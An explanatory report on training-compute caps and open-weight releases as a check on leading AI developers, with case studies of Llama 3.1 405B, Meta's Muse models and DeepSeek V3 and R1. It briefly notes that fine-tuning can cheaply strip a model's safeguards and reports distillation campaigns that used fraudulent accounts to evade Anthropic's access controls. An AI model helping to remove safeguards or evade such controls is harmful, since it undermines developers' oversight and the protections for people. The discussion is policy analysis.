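# Open-weight models near a training-compute cap as a counterweight to incumbent AI developers

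## Compute caps, open weights and the advantage of existing developers

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one AI model. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and people who fear what the most capable systems could do have proposed caps to limit their development. A cap might also protect the companies that already lead in AI, because they would keep the models they had trained and nobody who came later could build a bigger one. One proposed remedy is to let anyone download, for free, a model trained at or near the cap, which ought to reduce the leaders' advantage.

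### Weights, training compute and the cap

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for any input. During training, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Anyone with the finished weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A closed model stays with its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can use it only as a service.

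Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into a model. A simple formula gives a good estimate:

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two FLOP per connection, according to *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more. Only "active" weights count, meaning those that a token passes through. This matters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

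Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, its developer would have to use a smaller model or less data. A model with 100 billion active parameters could be trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion on about 16 trillion. The cap limits the product of model size and data, so developers can trade one for the other. When a developer keeps both figures secret, outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware. In Epoch AI's example, one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days at 125 trillion operations a second and 30 per cent utilisation performs 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

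Regulators like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), methods for measuring it exist, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. The report also notes that thresholds go out of date because better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability needs, and that training compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how people distribute and use a model. It also leaves out inference compute, the computing power used to run a model after training.

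Proposals set the training-compute cap at very different levels. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) both set it at 10²⁴ FLOP. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an initial cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, with a further limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) puts the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025.

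### How a cap could entrench incumbents

An incumbent is a developer that already has a leading model when a cap takes effect. Entrenchment is the lasting protection of incumbents from competitors. The suspicion that safety rules produce entrenchment is common, and is usually called regulatory capture. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, compares regulatory capture to established drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, accuses the AI developer Anthropic of regulatory capture, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* When more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for tools to slow development, The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that some reactions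 included the same complaint, that those at the frontier (the capability level of the best existing models) wanted government to block everyone else.

Those disputes concern testing rules and a coordinated slowdown. With a hard cap, the worry is that the limit itself would protect incumbents. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and existing models stay in use, as they would under the draft by Scher and colleagues. An incumbent could keep selling a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, while a newcomer with the same money and equally good researchers could use at most a tenth of that. The newcomer could not legally try the most obvious way to overtake a leader, which is a bigger training run.

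However, the effect on incumbents depends largely on the cap's design. Miotti's treaty would ban possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, so an incumbent would lose its oversized model along with the right to train another. If the cap is above every model trained so far, incumbents have no oversized model to keep and merely reach the cap first.

In that second case, a cap could even help the followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of cheaper, more efficient training. More developers can afford to reach any given level of performance (the access effect), but each developer can also reach a higher level than before (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead. A cap doesn't change the access effect, but it weakens the performance effect because the biggest spenders aren't allowed to train with more compute than the cap. Aguirre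 expects companies under his cap to focus on improving and specialising smaller systems, with plenty of room for startups.

Under a cap, a developer with better training methods would still have an advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year as algorithms improve. On that trend, a developer whose private methods are a year ahead gets as much from a run at the cap as a rival would get from a run three times as large, which the cap would forbid. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines a catalogue of past innovations, calculates how many would have fitted under caps of various sizes, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

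### What an incumbent has, and what a release hands over

An incumbent's advantage has at least six parts, and a release of weights transfers only one of them in full.

| What the incumbent holds | Does a release of weights hand it over? |
|---|---|
| The trained model | Yes, for the version in question, and permanently |
| Chips | No |
| Unpublished methods | Mostly no; outsiders can study the model, but the training recipe stays private |
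| Staff | No |
| Data | No; this covers both training data and records of use |
| Customers | No, though customers gain somewhere else to go |

The second to fifth rows reflect the difference between releasing a model and releasing the means to make it, which the word "open" tends to blur. Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it, but most "open" AI models come with little beyond the weights, so users cannot reproduce them from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The recipient of an open-weight model may modify it, but the release does not give them the ability to make the next one.

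Chips are probably the largest advantage that open weights do not transfer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the price of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at three to five billion dollars. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and most compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments. A cap on the training compute of a single model does little to narrow this gap. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, set out in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, the compute for trial models that a developer trains and then discards based on human judgment does not count towards the total for the model it keeps. A company with ten times the chips could therefore train many candidates at the cap and pick the best.

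Methods and staff move between developers more easily than chips do. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, and that several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. But the leading developers also copy others, and they can offer higher pay when hiring. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even after adjustment for living costs. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it.

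Customers give a developer data, which helps it attract more customers. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines send nothing back, so its developer usually lacks the feedback and interaction logs that a closed developer collects, as NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a 2024 US government analysis, observed. Customers also bring in capital. According to *Capital and Industry*, an online essay, OpenAI and Anthropic used an early technical lead to gain distribution through products such as ChatGPT, and that distribution then let them raise tens of billions of dollars for more computing power. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, add that the leading developers now sell applications that compete with those of startups that pay them for model access. These advantages don't depend on the leader's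 model staying secret, though an open alternative would at least give those startups another supplier.

### The case for open weights and its five conditions

The case for open release as a check on concentration gained wide support in July 2026, when technology companies including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among developers and in chips, cloud services and applications, and free customers from dependence on a single provider. Alderson argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that this competition restrains prices. Dozens of companies will host an open-weight model, generally at less than a tenth of a frontier model's cost per token, and the possibility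 that customers will switch limits what closed developers can charge.

The letter does not discuss caps, but the argument carries over and may gain something in the process. Without a cap, closed developers can answer any open release with a larger model. Under one, a released model near the limit is close to the largest that anybody may newly train, so a newcomer could start from it and compete on what it builds on top. For this to offset the incumbents' advantage, five things have to hold:

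1. Release. Some developer publishes the weights of a model at or near the cap.
2. Comparability. The model is about as capable as the closed models on the market, including any that incumbents trained before the cap.
3. Means to run. Other people can afford to run the model and adapt it to their purposes.
4. Continuity. Releases keep coming as methods improve, and they stay lawful.
5. Advantage located in the model. What protects incumbents is mainly the model itself, rather than their chips, methods, staff, data or customers.

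The releases of Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi between 2024 and 2026 each test one or more of these.

Open-weight models are usually compared with closed ones by their lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and the first open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, though for hacking skills it was six to seven months in October 2025. Users also need the means to run the models, and 27 per cent of the developers in Mozilla's 2026 survey named high infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge, more than named any other. The continued release of open-weight models depends on decisions that companies can reverse. Baidu, a Chinese developer, dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Meta has moved towards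 closed models.

The first and third conditions can also conflict. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, a fine-tuned model's training compute is that of the original model plus whatever the fine-tuning adds, and a distilled model inherits the compute of the model it learned from. Anyone who fine-tuned a model released at exactly the cap would therefore break the law. A useful release would have to be somewhat below the cap to leave room for further training.

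Sceptics focus on the fifth condition. In 2024, NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, because competing there also requires other resources, though they could make the market for applications more competitive. It also warned that open models might make the industry look competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and talent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise calls open models only a partial answer to concentration, since they still take compute to train and run. Both predictions are about markets without a compute cap, where the leaders can always spend more on the next model.

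### The conflict over release

People propose caps because they think that models beyond some level are too dangerous to build. A model just under the limit is therefore the most dangerous one the law allows, and under the first two conditions its developer would give it to everyone. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights after publication, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) found this tension throughout the proposals that AI executives published in the summer of 2026. Openness keeps a few companies from monopolising AI, but it can also put dangerous tools where no company can monitor or withdraw them.

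The letter's signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that closed models can be breached too and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and agrees that they strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he doubts that wide access favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a biological weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

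Lowering a cap over time makes the problem worse. Miotti expects the limit to fall as algorithms improve, and Aguirre would let an international agency lower it for the same reason. Miotti's treaty also requires states to rehearse emergency plans for halting the spread of a dangerous model, for example by withdrawing access to the developer's service. That works for a closed model that exceeds a lowered limit, but not for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

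## Llama 3.1 405B, an open release by a large company

On 23 July 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. The release was close to what supporters of the open-weight remedy have in mind, because a company with a vast supply of chips had trained one of the strongest models of its day and let almost anyone download it for free. Less than two years later Meta's flagship model was closed, and a few months after that the company was releasing weights again.

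### Performance against the closed models of 2024

Meta's Llama Team (2024) reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost fifty times as much as the largest Llama 2 model from the year before. The formula for training compute gives the same result when applied to 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). Every parameter counts as active because the model is not a mixture of experts. This is 38 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Miotti and Scher and colleagues propose, and about a twenty-sixth of Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP.

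Training used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The team measured about 400 trillion operations per second on each chip, and at that speed 16,000 chips would finish the training in about 67 days without interruption. A developer with 1,000 of the same chips would need about three years.

To choose the model's size, the team trained many small models, each with at most 10²² FLOP, and extrapolated the results to the full budget. This gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters. The results also suggested that, at large budgets, performance changes little when a model is slightly larger or smaller than optimal. A developer under a compute cap could therefore train a somewhat smaller model, which would cost less to run, without losing much performance.

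The team compared the finished model with three closed ones. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
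| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

Meta also asked people to compare the model's answers with those of other models on about 7,000 prompts. They rated it about level with GPT-4. The results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were mixed, and Claude was better at coding and reasoning.

Outside measurements mostly agree with Meta's. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the model 128 points on an index that combines many tests, the same as GPT-4o and two fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ranked second among the 67 models that Epoch AI tracked at the time. It did worse on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, scoring 8 per cent to Claude's 18. MSPowerUser's *Meta's Llama 3.1 scores impressive head-to-head comparison to GPT-4o* reported that it came third, behind the same two rivals, in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous answers.

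A later analysis, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), rated Llama 3.1 405B less favorably, with a composite score of 86 on four tests typical of the period, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Even so, the model was at worst moderately behind closed models released one or two months earlier.

The gap reopened seven weeks after Meta's release, when OpenAI launched o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A limit on training compute would not necessarily have prevented this, because o1 gained much of its ability from inference compute.

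### Why Meta gave away what others sell

When Meta released Llama 2, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models drive innovation by letting many more developers build with new technology (Fortune, 2023). The Llama Team likewise hoped that openly releasing its flagship model would lead to a wave of research.

Meta also had commercial reasons for the release. It earns its money mainly from advertising, so a free model cost it few sales, whereas OpenAI depended on selling access to its models. Free models put pressure on OpenAI's prices. They also encouraged outsiders to write tools and find improvements for Llama that Meta could use in its own products, and reduced the risk that Meta would come to depend on a rival's model. Economists call this commoditising a complement. A company gains when something people use alongside its main product becomes cheap.

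The strategy worked well for Meta, which had been behind. Fortune (2024) described the release of Llama 2 as the start of a remarkable comeback and judged that by July 2024 the Llama models had mostly caught up with closed rivals in speed and accuracy.

### The licence

Anyone could download Llama 3.1, but only under Meta's conditions. The best-known condition, in the *Llama 3.1 Community License*, applied to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release. They had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Fortune interpreted the original version of this clause, in the Llama 2 licence, as a move to lock out rivals such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

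The test counts users only in the month before release. A startup that passed 700 million users a year later could keep using Llama 3.1, but it would need permission for later versions, because the *Llama 3.2 Community License* repeats the clause with a new date. The clause is surprisingly well suited to limiting entrenchment, since it burdens companies that are already huge and spares newcomers. But it also lets Meta decide which other giants may use the model.

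Users must also follow a separate policy that lists forbidden uses. Anyone who distributes the model must include a copyright notice and display the words "Built with Llama". If someone uses Llama or its outputs to train another model and distributes the result, the new model's name must begin with "Llama". Meta has no technical way to enforce these rules on a machine it doesn't control, so it would have to go to court.

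Meta's licence for Llama 3, released three months earlier, had banned using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that the Llama 3.1 licence dropped this ban. This made the release considerably more useful to competitors, because from July 2024 a smaller developer could lawfully distil its own model from Llama 3.1 405B if it accepted the naming rule.

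### Does an open model shift any power?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West had already set out the main objection in a 2023 paper, *Open (for Business)*. In the passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), they argue that people expect "open" AI to deliver what the open-source movement promised for software, even though AI, unlike ordinary software, depends on specialised, costly resources held by a few large technology companies. In their view, releasing a model leaves power with the companies that own the chips and the routes to customers, and those companies may even benefit from outsiders' unpaid work on their systems.

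Llama 3.1 405B fits much of this description. Anyone can study how Meta trained it, but hardly anyone has the 16,000 H100s that Meta used. Even running it at the usual 16 bits per parameter takes more than one server with eight H100s, because the weights fill 810 gigabytes and the server has only 640 gigabytes of memory. The large cloud companies also remain important distributors. When Meta released another large model in 2026, people could download it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

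People who found the release useful can reasonably reply that they could do things with Llama that no closed model allows. For example, *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) examines how best to divide a large model among many chips, using the 70-billion and 405-billion versions of Llama 3.1, and cites the models' full accessibility for reproducible experiments as an advantage. Customers of a closed model cannot run such an experiment, because the developer decides how to arrange the weights on its chips.

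*The State of the Art Is Open*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Meta published, along with the weights, details of how it built the model. The details include the proportions of the training data (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text) and a count of the hardware faults that interrupted training. Another developer planning a large training run could learn a good deal from them, even without the data itself.

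The largest companies do not control all distribution either. By August 2026 Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues put that at twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

These replies are strong on research and applications. They are weaker against the claim about who can train the next leading model, since none of the examples involves a newcomer training one. A cap would only partly answer the objection, because it wouldn't change who has the chips.

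### Meta's retreat and return

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, raised hopes for open models. Meta released Llama 4 that April, and according to Cloutier and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick soon crushed those hopes. Meta responded by assembling an expensive new "superintelligence" team. On 8 April 2026 that team launched the first of a new family of models, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes as a step towards "personal superintelligence". Unlike with Llama 4, Meta did not release the weights.

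Four months later, on 10 August, Meta changed course and released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card. It also promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Zuckerberg defended distillation in an accompanying essay of more than 6,000 words. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) noted that the essay set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Meta distilled Glimmer from its own larger Muse system, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

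Meta's motives resembled those of 2023. It was behind again, and businesses were worried about their AI bills, as Reuters reported in Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Zuckerberg now also appealed to the national interest. He wrote that Chinese developers led in open weights partly because American developers faced more restrictions on training data, and he wanted the US government to remove such obstacles. He also opposed limits on foreign open models, which Fortune (2026) described as part of a coordinated media campaign by Meta.

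Glimmer was a respectable small model that scored slightly below Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6 on an independent index cited in Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*. Meta released the larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as a mixture of experts with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, that fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

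Meta released Glimmer, the less valuable of the two models, on more generous terms. It uses the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with few conditions, which the programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. For Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote its own licence with "limited commercial terms", under which many developers, though not all, may use the model for free.

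Other American companies released open weights in the same period. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before its closed GPT-5. The startup Thinking Machines released Inkling, and another startup, Reflection, announced Beam in October 2026. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin. He wrote that Muse Spark Open and Beam had moved American open models from largely irrelevant at the cutting edge to "behind but relevant", and that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would otherwise have been better than the best Western one. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by early December Amazon's Ergo had become the leading American open-weight model, about six months behind the best closed ones.

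### Would a cap make release more attractive?

Meta's history is relevant to two of the five conditions, release and continuity. Meta had no legal duty to publish Llama 3.1 and was free to keep Muse Spark closed. It opened its models when that helped it catch up. Zuckerberg plans to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, so future decisions may involve more people, but the company will still make them.

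A compute cap could give developers more reason to release their models' weights. Llama 3.1 405B was competitive for only a short time, but a model released near a cap should stay useful for longer, and so should the tools that outsiders build for it. Once several companies at the cap sell access to models of similar quality, each has less to lose by releasing its weights, and a company with another source of income has most of the reasons for release that Meta had in 2024.

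However, a company can more easily give away a model when a better one is on the way. Meta increased training compute almost fiftyfold in the year between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods alone would take about three and a half years to deliver an equivalent gain. A developer at the cap would therefore be giving away something close to the best model it could offer for some time. OpenAI gave up much less when it published gpt-oss, because it had GPT-5 ready. The different terms for Glimmer and Muse Spark Open suggest that even a willing company would attach more conditions to a model at the cap.

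A cap's effect on open releases probably depends on how a company makes money. It would give followers with other income more reason to publish, and companies that rely on selling model access more reason not to. One willing company may be enough for a release, because everybody can use the same download, but a steady supply requires a willing company every year. Sixteen months passed between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, during which the strongest open-weight models came from China. A regime that relied on open weights would have to require releases or pay for them to guarantee a supply.

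## DeepSeek V3 and R1, near-frontier models from a smaller developer

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released the weights of V3, a model about as capable as OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. Training V3 took less than a tenth of the compute Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, and technology shares fell sharply. Both releases bear on comparability, the second of the five conditions, because they came from a developer that used far fewer chips than Meta. They also led to a dispute about how much DeepSeek had relied on the outputs of other companies' models.

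### V3's training compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For each token, a router activates eight of 256 experts (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025).

If the router in this design favours a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to the score the router uses to choose each expert. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bias does not affect how much the chosen experts' outputs count.

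DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | up to 16,000 H100s | 2,048 H800s |

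V3 used about a twelfth of Llama's compute, but still three times what a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. V3 used less compute than Llama almost entirely because it has fewer active parameters, since the two developers used similar amounts of text.

Pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, took DeepSeek 2.664 million chip-hours. This works out at about 343 trillion operations per second on each chip, somewhat below the 400 trillion that Meta measured. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek compensated by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and by scheduling communication between chips to overlap with computation.

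Much of V3's method was already public. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixtures of experts to a 2020 Google translation system, notes that DeepSeek published its own variant in January 2024, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. An incumbent could have used the same techniques with far more chips, and once DeepSeek's report appeared, it could also copy DeepSeek's refinements.

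DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well overall as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. V3 was weaker than both on factual questions in English and slightly behind Claude on software engineering. Independent tests by Cloutier and colleagues support the comparison with GPT-4o. V3 scored 94.1 on their composite, just behind GPT-4o's 95.5 and well ahead of Llama 3.1 405B.

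### What the published cost left out

The V3 report puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million, training the model to handle longer documents for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000.

The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. If most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, as Epoch AI found, the omitted spending may well exceed the published figure. A newcomer with $5.6 million could not have produced V3 without knowing what DeepSeek had learned from its experiments.

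Aguirre's accounting rules also leave out discarded trial models, so a cap would not limit the experiments, where companies with more chips have the greater advantage. It would limit the compute used to train the finished model, which DeepSeek kept low.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The first version, R1-Zero, used nothing else. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure:

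1. The model writes 16 answers to a question in mathematics, programming or logic, each with its reasoning.
2. Software checks each final answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running the code against tests. It also checks that the answer has the required format. It does not grade the reasoning.
3. Each answer receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
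4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one step.

Suppose that four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the model. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second model, usually of similar size to the first. Comparing answers within a group makes the second model unnecessary.

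R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The score reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers combined 16 attempts at each problem. The answers grew longer during training, and the model began to check and revise its work without being shown how.

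But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at general tasks such as writing. To produce R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples and then did more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, only slightly better than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well a model answers people's general requests, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

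### R1 against o1, and what followed

R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, R1 was 12.1 points behind o1 on a composite score for reasoning models. An updated version, R1-0528, closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. By then, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had advanced the frontier.

Cloutier and colleagues also claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they have a point about the tests, because R1 was strongest where software could check the answer, and many commercial tasks can't be checked that way. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 was weak at using tools such as search engines and hardly better than V3 at software engineering, where slow tests had limited reinforcement learning.

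R1 was quickly useful to other developers. DeepSeek published its method in detail and released several smaller models trained on R1's outputs, which reasoned better than the original versions. By mid-2025 DeepSeek had released six models with V3's architecture, including one for writing formal mathematical proofs, and *Assembly of Experts* had constructed new "Chimera" variants from the family.

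DeepSeek released V4, its next major generation, on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026). Because V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3, it took about a third more compute per training token. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that chips from the Chinese company Huawei fully support V4, which could reduce DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia.

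DeepSeek put V4 roughly three to six months behind the best closed models, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. The gap varied considerably by task. In the release scores listed in Handy AI's *Model Drop*, V4 had a rating of 3206 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, V4 scored 57.9 per cent and Gemini 75.6 per cent. V3 had also been relatively weak on facts. Reinforcement learning may help less on factual questions, since practice at solving problems does not supply missing knowledge.

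### Why distillation saves compute

A developer can train a model to reason by letting it discover good answers through trial and error, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, or by distilling the ability from a "teacher" model that already reasons well into its own "student" model. With distillation, the student's developer avoids most of the failed attempts because the teacher's developer has already run them.

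DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for R1 gives an idea of how much compute distillation can save. The 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion. One pass over them with 37 billion active parameters takes about 10²¹ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train V3. Most of the examples came from an earlier version of R1, but training on another company's outputs would take no more compute. DeepSeek also distilled reasoning from an R1-series model into V3 during V3's post-training. The reported $10,000 cost of that post-training excludes the cost of training the R1-series model.

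Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can grade the student's outputs to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, or write new tasks for the student to train on. The student must still start from a good base model, so distillation saves much more on post-training than on pre-training.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Developers routinely distil their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on models from OpenAI and other American companies, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In the disclosure, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs automatically and of using third-party services to hide their requests.

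Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's requests included asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within a day.

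The number of exchanges is an imperfect guide to their value. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were under one per cent of the total, but they were equal in number to nearly a fifth of the examples used to fine-tune R1.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek and five other companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

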